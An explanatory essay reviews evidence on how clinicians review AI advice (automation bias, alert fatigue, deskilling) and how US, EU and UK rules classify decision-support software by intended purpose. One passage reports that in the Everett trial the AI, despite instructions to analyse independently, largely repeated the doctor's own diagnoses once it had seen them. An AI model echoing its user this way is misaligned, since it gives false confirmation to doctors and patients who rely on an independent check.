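Some doctors do much better than the system that advises them. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) deliberately tested a system where it was weak. On the records of 6,928 patients with probable sepsis, the system's recommendations appeared better overall than the doctors' treatment, but not in some types of complex case. The researchers then gave six complex written cases to 228 American critical-care doctors, who had to choose a combination of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Five experts had graded every possible choice in advance.

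Doctors who saw a single recommended treatment made an optimal choice 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the recommendation. Many chose a plan with slightly more or less of the fluid or drug than the AI recommended, and they did so more often when the recommendation was poor. Some wrote that the advice had made them reconsider the patient. The group also showed automation bias. They chose the exact plan the AI recommended in 26.8% of cases, compared with 8.0% without advice, and this increase was about as large for bad advice as for good.

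Doctors chose optimally 47.1% of the time without advice and 56.3% of the time with it, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment shows that weak advice need not do harm, but it does not establish that such advice helps.

The study also tested the common assumption that people review an AI's advice better when the AI has less autonomy. Some doctors saw two or three options to consider, and others saw only options to avoid. Both formats leave more of the reasoning to the doctor than a single recommendation does. Doctors who saw options to avoid chose optimally only 42.9% of the time, significantly less often than those who saw one recommendation. Doctors who saw several options chose optimally 47.9% of the time, and some complained about contradictory suggestions. Moving from level 4 of the Sheridan and Verplank scale (one recommendation) to level 3 (a few options)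 can make advice harder to use without improving review.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, found that wrong advice hardly affected 153 primary-care doctors who were diagnosing skin diseases from photographs. Lay people's accuracy on a simpler task fell by 21.1 percentage points when the AI was wrong and a language model explained its answer. Xu and colleagues attribute the doctors' resilience to expertise, and medical students were more easily misled than doctors on the same task. But without help, the doctors named the right disease first in only 11.5% of cases. They had few correct answers to lose, so the result is weaker evidence that doctors catch errors than it first appears.

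*AI-based Clinical Decision Support*, a 2025 Kenyan study of AI Consult, provides some of the strongest evidence from real clinics that advice can reduce error. Unlike most advisory software, the tool checks what the clinician has already written, and it interrupts only with red alerts. At first, many clinicians left red alerts unresolved. Penda Health then had respected colleagues coach them and gave them feedback on how they used the tool. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to about 20%, compared with about 40% among clinicians who could not see the alerts.

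The same software, with the same clinicians, therefore became more useful when managers worked on how people responded to it. But even good evidence that software catches clinicians' errors doesn't show that clinicians catch the software's errors.

The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) helps explain why results differ so much. Where people outperformed the AI, the two together did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone, but where the AI outperformed people, the two together did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, showed signs of gains.

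One explanation is that people who are better at the task can tell when the AI's advice is worth taking. If so, review becomes weaker as systems improve, unless people keep some knowledge the system lacks. Two experiments fit this explanation: the Sivaraman experiment, where the doctors were better than the system on those cases, and the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, where the software was better than the doctors.

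### Alert fatigue

A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. Many of these alerts concerned interactions that the doctor already knew about or that did not matter for the patient.

Overriding an alert can be the right decision. Nanji and colleagues (2014) found that clinicians overrode 52.6% of alerts in outpatient prescribing, and reviewers judged about half of the overrides they examined appropriate. The other half are a concern because a doctor who has learned to close warnings quickly may also close an important one. Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that primary-care clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received in a visit, and were also less likely to accept reminders when more of them were repeats.

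Even fairly accurate software can produce mostly false alarms when the condition is rare. Let *p* be the share of patients who have the condition, *s* the share of those patients whom the software flags, and *f* the share of healthy patients whom it flags by mistake. The share of alerts that are correct is then

*ps* / [*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*].

If 1% of patients have a condition, and the software flags 80% of them and 5% of patients without it, about 14% of its alerts are correct. A nurse who assumed every alert was false would be right about 86% of the time.

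In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published an independent evaluation of an early version of the sepsis program described above, covering 38,455 hospital stays. Hundreds of American hospitals were already using the program, which was made by the records company Epic. It flagged 33% of the patients who had sepsis and 17% of those who did not. Because sepsis occurred in only about 7% of stays, 88% of the alerts were false. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the program flagged only 183, or 7%, whose doctors had not given antibiotics promptly. The other alerts were false or concerned patients whom doctors were already treating.

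A nurse on one ward could not have discovered this. Sánchez points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge how a program performs across a population. They may notice that the program is often wrong and ignore it, but they cannot see the cases it misses. Human review of each alert is therefore a poor way to find out that the whole system works badly.

Epic has since updated the program. In the 2026 evaluation described earlier, the new version detected 60% of cases in advance without a larger share of false alarms. This is a clear improvement, although the hospitals and thresholds differed from those in 2021. The new version still produces about three to seven false alarms for every correct one.

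Language models can read a whole patient record and comment on a particular entry, whereas older software mostly matched drugs against a fixed list. Yet clinicians in the Kenyan trial left much of AI Consult's sound advice unused. Fatigue is one possible reason, but a clinician may also lack the recommended drug or test, or may know something about the patient that is not in the record. The expert panel considered most of the clinicians' choices unjustified, so the last two reasons probably do not explain most of the unused advice.

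### Loss of skill

A reviewer who rarely does the task alone may lose the ability to judge someone else's answer. Researchers can measure this in colonoscopy, because AI software can mark possible growths on the screen and doctors can also work with it switched off. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In one randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, the software raised this rate from 40.4% to 54.8%.

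Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The study covered 19 experienced doctors and 1,443 examinations. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a difference of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Budzyń and colleagues did not assign examinations to the two periods at random, so the patients may have differed, or something else may have changed at the centres. If the software did cause the fall, the doctors may have come to rely on its markings and searched less carefully without them. Reduced attention may explain more of the fall than reduced ability, because three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over years.

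A Norwegian study did not find the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had the software, while they used it, and after it was removed. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
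|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

In the Norwegian study, the software helped inexperienced doctors while they used it. After its removal, neither they nor the experienced doctors performed significantly differently from before they had it. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the change in the odds of finding a polyp ran from a 24% decrease to a 12% increase. The best estimate from Poland was a 31% decrease in the odds of finding an adenoma. The Norwegian result therefore counts against an effect that large, but a smaller one remains possible.

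The two studies also tested different situations. The Polish doctors worked without AI at centres where it had become routine, while the Norwegian doctors knew that they had entered a phase without it and that researchers were counting polyps, so they may have concentrated harder. Ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill among the inexperienced doctors, since the first and last phases were on average about 17 months apart.

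Some evidence suggests that clinicians can learn from using AI. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared the later, independent work of six doctors and found that those who had trained with the software scored better on quality measures. In the 2025 Kenyan study, the share of visits in which AI Consult's first check was red fell from about 45% to about 35% among clinicians who saw the alerts. They seem to have learned to avoid some mistakes before the tool flagged them.

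One possible explanation for these results is that feedback on a finished attempt builds skill, while help during the task can replace it. The colonoscopy software marks growths as the doctor searches, whereas AI Consult comments on what the clinician has already written. No study has compared the two directly or followed doctors long enough to show the effects of ten years of assisted work. Loss of skill could plausibly weaken human review, but the current evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for automation bias or alert fatigue.

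### The argument against relying on oversight

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring human review may do harm if people are unreliable reviewers. He examines 41 policies from around the world. Some forbid decisions made by software alone, some require that an official be able to overrule the software, and others require the official's involvement to be meaningful.

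Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask of them. They follow wrong advice, reject right advice, and cannot reliably tell the two apart. Even so, he argues, the policies make it easier to adopt flawed software, because an agency can answer doubts about an algorithm's accuracy or fairness by saying that a person makes the final decision. The project can then go ahead with those doubts unresolved. When something goes wrong, responsibility falls on the official who signed off rather than on those who chose or built the software.

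This effect matters even when reviewers catch many errors, because heavier use can cancel the gain from review, as the earlier calculation showed. Green proposes requiring an agency to show that the software suits the decision and to provide evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public would then be able to review that justification before the agency adopts the software.

His conclusion is stronger in some settings than in others. Many of the policies he studied concern officials who never learn whether a decision was right, such as judges who see a risk score for a defendant. Doctors often do learn, and the electrocardiogram study suggests that they can catch most errors of a kind they know well. But his demand for evidence is reasonable in medicine too, because catching 34% of errors and catching 75% justify very different uses of the same software.

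Some researchers reply that poor design causes much of the problem, and that people should commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. Xu and colleagues recommend this order because it preserves independent reasoning. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, Xu says that doctors deferred especially strongly when they saw a language model's explanation first.

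The data only partly support this reply. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, half the doctors saw the AI's suggestion at once and half gave their own diagnosis first. Among doctors who saw a language model's explanation, the share who were right only when the AI was right was 19 percentage points higher in the group that saw the suggestion at once. But once both groups had the same information, their final accuracy did not differ. The doctors in the study by Chanda and colleagues also wrote down their own answers first, and they still abandoned a third of their correct answers when the software disagreed.

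A randomised trial with language-model advice found even less benefit from committing to an answer before seeing the advice. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American doctors up to six written cases. Some doctors saw the AI's analysis before forming their own, and others entered their own first. The AI then compared the two analyses and criticised each diagnosis. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, those who entered their own first scored 82%, and those with only conventional resources scored 75%.

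Overall, scores did not differ significantly between doctors who saw the AI's output first and those who committed to their own answer first. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the doctors who saw the AI's output first did better by 8.9 percentage points. The AI was usually right in these cases, so following it helped. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial gives little evidence about which order helps doctors catch more of them. Among doctors who committed first, reviewing the AI's output lowered the score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 8% of cases.

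Everett and colleagues also noticed that having the doctor commit to a diagnosis first can compromise the AI's independence. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 3% of the time when the AI worked first, and 48% of the time when it had seen the doctor's answers. This was despite the AI having been instructed to analyse the case independently. A doctor may then take the agreement as confirmation when the AI is partly repeating the doctor's own answers. A designer can avoid this by having the AI complete its analysis before it receives the doctor's.

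The second part of the reply is that software should interrupt rarely, and only for a specific reason. AI Consult works roughly this way, and the fall in clinicians' errors is evidence for the approach, although the study did not compare it with a version that interrupted more often.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi and colleagues, 2026) tested selective warnings about an AI's advice. The trial gave 72 doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw a figure for ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each case, a coloured signal showing how far to trust the recommendation. The signal was based on ratings from three language models from different families. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not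 (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial does not show which cue caused the improvement, but it is direct evidence that a better design can reduce the damage from wrong advice.

When warnings are rare, people may treat the absence of one as reassurance. If the three models share a blind spot with ChatGPT, the signal is green when the advice is wrong, and the doctor has even less reason to check it. The British screening readers and the Australian students did worse in this kind of situation than they would have alone. Designers therefore have to measure how people behave when the software gives no warning, as well as how they respond when it does.

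### Conditions under which review works

To catch errors, people need enough time to check an answer and something to check it against. Hunton, The and Ilgen (2026) argue in *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI* that heavy workloads and lack of sleep make clinicians less able to recognise a wrong answer, and that a confident reply can remove the unease that would normally prompt a doctor to ask a colleague. Yet the doctors in the 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues had more than 12 minutes per case, as long as many real consultations, and wrong advice still misled them.

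Having independent information to check the AI against matters more. In mammography and colonoscopy, a doctor can compare the AI's mark with the image underneath, and AI assistance has improved detection in randomised trials, including a large Swedish one. Sánchez contrasts this with open-ended diagnosis, where checking a conclusion takes much the same reasoning as reaching it. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors had access to better answers but apparently could not tell when to accept them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, reports that people defer more to advice as it becomes harder to verify.

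Hunton and colleagues point out that doctors are most likely to consult AI about problems at the edge of their knowledge, where they are least able to judge the reply. An organisation can partly correct for this by sending such questions to a specialist, but then the specialist's time limits how many cases the software can help with. If no suitable reviewer exists, requiring someone to sign off adds little protection.

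Alerts need to be rare enough for people to read and specific enough for them to check. The right threshold depends on how much harm a missed case does and how much attention a false alarm takes. A hospital can calculate the expected share of correct alerts before switching a program on, using the formula above and its own patients' data. If hospitals had done this with the first sepsis program, they would have known that nearly nine alerts in ten would be false.

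Reviewers also need to keep doing some of the work themselves. The Norwegian doctors went back to unassisted examinations for a whole phase of the study, and a hospital could schedule similar periods and compare detection rates. If the software is good, patients examined without it may lose some benefit. For inexperienced doctors in Norway, switching the software on had added 7.6 percentage points to the share of examinations in which they found a polyp.

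These conditions are hard to check when the AI is rarely wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a lung-cancer trial in which pathologists made 5,264 readings with AI assistance. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of them (2.3%), while 9.1% of the readings changed from a wrong diagnosis to a right one. Pathologists reviewing such a system seldom have an error to catch, so a hospital would need thousands of cases to estimate from its own records how often they catch one.

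Sánchez proposes that hospitals measure how often clinicians disagree with the software and how well they perform without it. The disagreement rate alone is ambiguous, because a doctor who overrides 20% of suggestions may be catching every error or discarding good advice. To tell the difference, someone has to establish the right answer independently for a sample of cases, including cases where the doctor and the software agreed.

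## Intended use as a legal category

Regulators usually have to classify a program before hospitals can measure how often their doctors catch its errors in use. They therefore rely heavily on the maker's statement of its intended use, and a maker can gain a lot by describing a modest role. In the United States, software intended to support a doctor's judgment may need no regulatory review, while software that makes similar suggestions with more authority may need clearance before its maker can sell it.

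The third premise of the argument for low-autonomy roles is that the assigned role describes actual use. This premise has legal consequences. If the maker's description is wrong, patients may depend on software that no regulator has examined and that doctors do not check in the way the maker expected.

### The American exemption for decision support

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including software for diagnosing or treating disease. Congress narrowed this authority in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which took some clinical decision support out of the legal definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance dated 29 January, explains how the agency reads the exemption. A software function is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

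1. The maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test on a sample, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
2. The maker intends it to display, analyse or print medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. The maker intends it to support a health professional, or give the professional recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
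4. The maker intends it to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, and does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

Criteria 1 and 2 sort software by the data it uses. A single glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but a continuous glucose monitor's readings form a pattern, and software that analyses them is still a device. Similarly, software can use a radiologist's written report without becoming a device, but software that analyses the scan itself is a device. These criteria have little to do with autonomy. The mammography tools described earlier are devices because they analyse images, no matter how much control the radiologist keeps.

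Criterion 3 is closer to the idea of a low-autonomy role. Software may inform or influence a professional's decision, but its maker must not intend it to replace or direct the professional's judgment. A list of treatment options meets the criterion, even if the software ranks them. Recommendations to patients or their carers do not, because the exemption covers only advice to professionals. The Cedars-Sinai app's suggestions to the doctor might therefore qualify for the exemption, but the possible diagnoses it shows the patient would not. However, the FDA chooses not to enforce the device rules for some low-risk software that patients use.

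For software to meet criterion 4, the FDA recommends that the maker state the intended users and patients, identify the data the software needs, and describe in plain language how the maker developed and tested the algorithm. The software should also show the information it has about the individual patient and flag missing or unexpected data.

### Single recommendations, urgency and automation bias

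The previous guidance, from 2022, treated any specific recommendation or risk score as a directive, so software that produced one failed criterion 3. The FDA relaxed this in January 2026. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency now intends to exercise "enforcement discretion". The software is still legally a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against it.

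In the FDA's examples, small differences in intended use determine whether software benefits from the new policy. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease benefits, but one that predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours does not. Software that assigns patients with chronic low back pain to a single course of care also benefits, but not if the patients' back pain comes from a recent injury.

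The FDA has also changed which criterion covers urgency. In 2022, software that supported a time-critical decision failed criterion 3. The agency now considers urgency under criterion 4, reasoning that a professional in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. An emergency alarm fails under both the 2022 version and the current one. The agency made the change on 6 January and removed some leftover wording on 29 January.

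The FDA's reasoning rests partly on automation bias, the tendency to follow incorrect advice or to fail to act because no advice appeared. The agency argues that urgency makes both errors more likely. Its remedy is to give professionals enough time and information to judge for themselves. The experiments described earlier suggest that this is not enough, because wrong advice misled even doctors who had ample time or could see the software's sources.

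None of the four criteria requires a maker to show how often professionals catch the software's errors. The guidance comes closest when it notes that some developers may need usability tests to find out whether their software meets criterion 4. The exemption therefore depends on giving professionals an opportunity for review, which a maker can do without knowing whether they use it.

The new policy on single recommendations is easier to defend. In the sepsis-treatment experiment, doctors who saw several options did no better than doctors who saw one, so a rule that favours lists of options may not protect anyone.

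### Two products under the guidance

One of the FDA's examples of how the criteria work is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Another is an alarm that searches patients' medical information for signs of sepsis. Both have low-autonomy roles because a professional decides on any treatment.

| Criterion | Antibiotic program | Sepsis alarm |
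|---|---|---|
| 1. No analysis of images, signals or patterns | Met | Met if it uses only separate entries in the record, but not if it analyses hourly pulse and oxygen readings |
| 2. Works on medical information | Met | Met on the same condition |
| 3. Supports a professional without directing | Not met, because it names one drug, but the FDA will not enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate | Not met, because it gives a specific diagnostic output |
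| 4. Lets the professional review the basis | Met if the maker supplies the recommended information | Not met, because the decision is urgent |
| Result | A device in law, without enforcement | A device under full oversight |

The antibiotic program would stop being a device if it gave the doctor a ranked list of suitable drugs instead of one. It would come under full oversight if it also analysed spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection. If it mistook a kidney infection for a bladder infection, as in the earlier example, a list of three drugs would hardly be safer than a single recommendation, although only the single recommendation makes the program a device.

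The FDA treats the alarm more strictly even though it proposes no therapy. This is reasonable because staff have little time to question the alarm and, as the earlier evaluations showed, cannot see the cases it misses. The sepsis program in those evaluations closely resembles the FDA's example, so it also seems to be a device.

Whether software is regulated as a device can also depend on the documents it provides. In one example, software that ranks cancer drugs by the results of clinical studies is exempt, partly because it gives the doctor the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient. In another, similar software for depression treatments is a device because it does neither. Its maker could make it exempt by adding both features, even if doctors never opened the reports.

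Congress allowed the Secretary of Health and Human Services to bring exempt software back under regulation, after public comment, if the Secretary finds that a function is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. But someone would first have to notice the harm, and the FDA does not examine exempt software before hospitals start using it.

### Device law in the European Union

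European law also starts from the maker's stated purpose, but it exempts much less. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, the maker sets out the intended purpose in the label, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation. Rule 11 puts software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions in class IIa or higher. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent body has to assess the maker's compliance for class IIa and above.

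A maker therefore gains little in Europe by leaving the final decision to a doctor. The EU's Court of Justice had similarly held, in a 2017 case brought by Snitem, a French trade association, and the French branch of Philips, that a program which uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions, contraindications and excessive doses is a medical device, even though it does not act on the body. The FDA lists alerts about drug interactions among the functions that can be exempt. The same alert can therefore be regulated as a device in the EU but not in the United States, even if the doctor keeps the same control in both.

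European makers still have a reason to describe their products modestly. Rule 11 applies only to software with a medical purpose, so a maker can avoid it by presenting a product as a record-keeping tool or a wellness coach. Such a description is easier to check for conventional software, whose functions are fixed, than for a language model that will discuss almost anything.

### The FDA's questions about generative AI

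On 18 August 2026, the FDA asked for public comment on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. The FDA says its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, "does not represent draft or final guidance". The paper changes no policy and sets no requirements for device makers.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) proposes rating the risk of each software function on two axes. One is the function's activity, which has four levels: giving non-directive information, directing action, taking action under a professional's supervision, and acting fully autonomously. The other is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

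The examples show why the FDA wants both, and how the grid avoids the main weakness of a pure autonomy scale. According to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a firm that helps companies get devices cleared, advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low on the grid. Advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain or how to adjust a dose of long-acting insulin is high. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection ranks below autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

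Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the FDA sees a continuum between informing and directing. An output can become more directive as it becomes more specific, personal or action-oriented, even if it avoids words such as "recommend" and "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. Innolitics interprets the FDA's paper more strictly, as ruling that the phrase makes no difference.

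For example, a chatbot might tell a patient that people with the same symptoms and blood results usually stop taking a drug immediately, and suggest talking to a doctor. The patient could reasonably stop taking the drug that evening, even though the chatbot did not tell them to.

Long conversations make the problem harder. Suppose a patient asks what a high potassium result means and gets a general explanation. The patient then mentions a kidney condition, lists several medicines, and asks which one to skip tonight. Each reply may follow naturally from the last, yet the software has moved from informing the patient to directing them, even though its maker changed nothing. The FDA asks how its framework should treat such conversations. According to Innolitics, the agency would judge them by where they could realistically lead. It also proposes testing whether a device stays within its scope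 over many turns and under deliberate pressure, and would count excessive refusal as a failure.

The FDA is also considering whether patient-facing functions carry more risk, since patients may be less able to judge an answer. It raises a similar question about software for generalists rather than specialists. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that this resembles criterion 4, which also depends on whether the user can evaluate the advice. But the two frameworks do not match exactly, and the January guidance still applies.

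Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's paper does not explain when a generative AI function counts as a device or how much evidence each part of the grid would require. A company that offers a health chatbot as general information can therefore learn how the FDA might rate the chatbot's risk, but not whether the FDA would regulate it.

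### Reactions to the discussion paper

The comment period closed on 19 October. RAPS's *GenAI*, an article from a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports more than 500 comments, which gave conflicting advice. On 3 November, the FDA still only planned to develop a policy, according to Reuter (2026) in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* The policy could take a long time. Covington notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance came years later.

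The best-argued objection comes from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but asks for objective criteria and worked examples for placing a product on them. It warns that sharp boundaries would encourage makers to "design around category boundaries rather than around actual risk". The Chamber represents device makers and AI developers, which have an interest in lighter rules, but the January guidance already contains boundaries of this kind, since a maker can change a product's legal status by replacing one recommendation with a list.

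The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also asks the FDA not to presume that software is riskier because patients use it. The Chamber wants the agency to consider the whole path from an output to a clinical action, including whether a qualified person reviews the output. A tool that collects questions for a patient's next appointment would then be rated less risky than one that recommends an immediate change of medication. This distinction is sensible, but the approach would also lower a tool's risk rating for having a reviewer, and the evidence on catch rates suggests that the size of the reduction should depend on what the reviewer catches.

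Health-care providers are more concerned about who is responsible for errors. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because the companies are best placed to evaluate them. This position resembles Green's objection about misplaced blame. Holding a doctor formally responsible for an answer does little to make it safer if the doctor cannot independently check it.

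A device from the company UpDoc suggests how a maker can give a language model a fixed purpose. According to Innolitics, the FDA cleared the device in December 2025 with a narrow language-model function under a clinician's supervision. Patients saw a conversational interface, but a fixed protocol operated behind it. With such a design, the maker can enforce the limit on the system's role instead of only stating it in a chatbot's disclaimer.

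### The British workshop on intended purpose

Britain's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), examined the same difficulty through its AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and regulators work through problems with AI medical devices. At a workshop on 5 February 2026, regulators, clinicians, companies, patient representatives and others discussed whether a maker can set a fixed intended purpose for a language model. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* reports the participants' views, not MHRA policy.

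The workshop used two real products, TORTUS and Nu. TORTUS listens to consultations and drafts clinical notes and letters. Its maker has declared it a class I device, the lowest-risk class. Nu is a health coach from Numan, which presents it as a wellness tool rather than a medical device. Numan planned to let it explain users' blood test results.

Participants thought Nu would approach the boundary when it began to interpret an individual's medical data or claimed to manage, diagnose or treat a condition. But they found it hard to define the boundary by subject. Telling someone to walk 10,000 steps a day is usually lifestyle advice, though they felt it could be medical advice if the person was taking an obesity drug. They also could not tell from the current rules whether "you are anaemic" counts as a diagnosis if "you have low iron" does not.

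On one view, phrasing matters considerably, because "You have this disease" makes a product look like a medical device, while "You may have this disease" leaves the judgment to the user. The FDA's discussion paper suggests a different approach, because a personal and specific answer can direct a patient even when its wording is cautious. A maker could easily have a model add "may" to every answer, and many users would probably act as before. The FDA's approach is harder to evade, but it leaves a maker less certain how its product will be classified.

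The participants agreed with the FDA's direction on disclaimers. They did not consider a maker's stated intent or a phrase such as "Not a substitute for a doctor's advice" sufficient, and wanted products classified by what they do and what risks they pose. A language model's output does not always match its maker's intent. The participants recommended technical limits, such as restricting answers to predefined uses or disabling diagnostic outputs in tools that are not for clinical use.

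Participants expected that such limits would make a product less interesting to users, and that some users would turn to general chatbots without the same restrictions. They therefore wanted unregulated language models to stop giving medical advice. Device law alone can hardly achieve this, since it depends on the maker intending a medical purpose, which the maker of a general chatbot can deny.

TORTUS's intended role depends on clinicians checking its notes, but participants expected that clinicians might stop checking as they came to trust it. Participants called this a "reliance bias paradox", because good performance would weaken the safeguard. The draft would in practice become the final record, even though the product's label and software had not changed. A closer connection to patients' electronic records would make any errors more serious.

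The MHRA report also notes that makers of wellness products, unlike makers of medical devices, do not have to monitor their products after sale, even though a wellness product can gradually acquire medical functions. As a result, nobody has to check for changes that would bring the product under regulation. Participants proposed that makers of products near the boundary publish a "Disqualification Statement" explaining why their product is not a medical device and how they prevent it from becoming one. The MHRA could not enforce these statements, but they would give outsiders a specific claim to test.

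### The European AI Act

Outside medicine, the EU's AI Act of 2024 offers an explicit exemption for supporting roles. The Act treats AI as high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products, including many medical devices, or if it serves one of the purposes on a list that includes hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits. Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed purpose if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The provider, which is the Act's term for the company that develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name, can rely on any one of four conditions:

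- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, for example by polishing the language of a finished text.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as translating or indexing the documents.

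The exemption never covers profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics, such as their likely performance at work. A program that puts job applications into a standard format could qualify, but one that ranks the applicants could not, even if a recruiter reads every application before deciding.

This idea of support is stricter than the one in the American guidance, where a ranked list of treatments helps a product qualify. But the provider itself makes the first judgment under Article 6(3). It must document its reasoning, register the system in an EU database and show the documents to the authorities on request. The authorities can reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

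The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to assess the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour. Staff asking an adult dosing program about children, as in the earlier calculation, is a predictable case. However, a provider that has classified its product as a preparatory tool, and therefore not high-risk, does not have to do this assessment, even though it might show that people use the product for more than preparation.

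Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's intended purpose after sale so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. For example, an employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants would become responsible for risk management, technical documentation and the assessment of compliance. The original provider generally has to cooperate and supply information, unless it had clearly specified that the system was not to be turned into a high-risk one.

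The rule works best when a company makes a deliberate decision. It is harder to apply if individual recruiters start pasting applications into a chatbot that their employer bought for writing letters. The chatbot's use has changed, but it may be unclear whether anyone has changed its intended purpose, or when the employer did so by tolerating the practice.

These duties are not yet in force. The Act originally applied most high-risk rules from August 2026 and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. No record therefore exists yet of how providers use the exemption in Article 6(3) or how often authorities disagree with them.

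### Reliance on a credit score

European data-protection law already has a test based on what people do with a system's output. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them if it is based solely on automated processing. The exceptions, which include explicit consent, come with safeguards such as a right to human intervention.

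SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that its scores fell outside this rule because it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a SCHUFA score. When the applicant asked for information about the score, SCHUFA described its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy.

The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to refusal. The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation, and the lender would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

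The ruling matters for low-autonomy roles because SCHUFA only gave a score to another company, which was free to ignore it. The court nevertheless looked at how lenders behaved. On this approach, whether a system has a supporting role depends on what its users do, and a regulator could investigate this by measuring how often they depart from the score.

The court did not define how strong the reliance must be. A lender that follows a score in 99% of cases presumably draws strongly on it, but it is unclear whether one that follows it in 80% does. Agreement rates are also as ambiguous here as they are in medicine. The maker of a score may not know how its customers use it, so its own legal position is uncertain. Classifying a product by its intended purpose avoids this problem because the maker can settle the classification before sale. The ruling concerns rights under the GDPR and does not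 classify products, so it supplements the device rules and the AI Act without replacing their tests.

### New York's hiring-tool law

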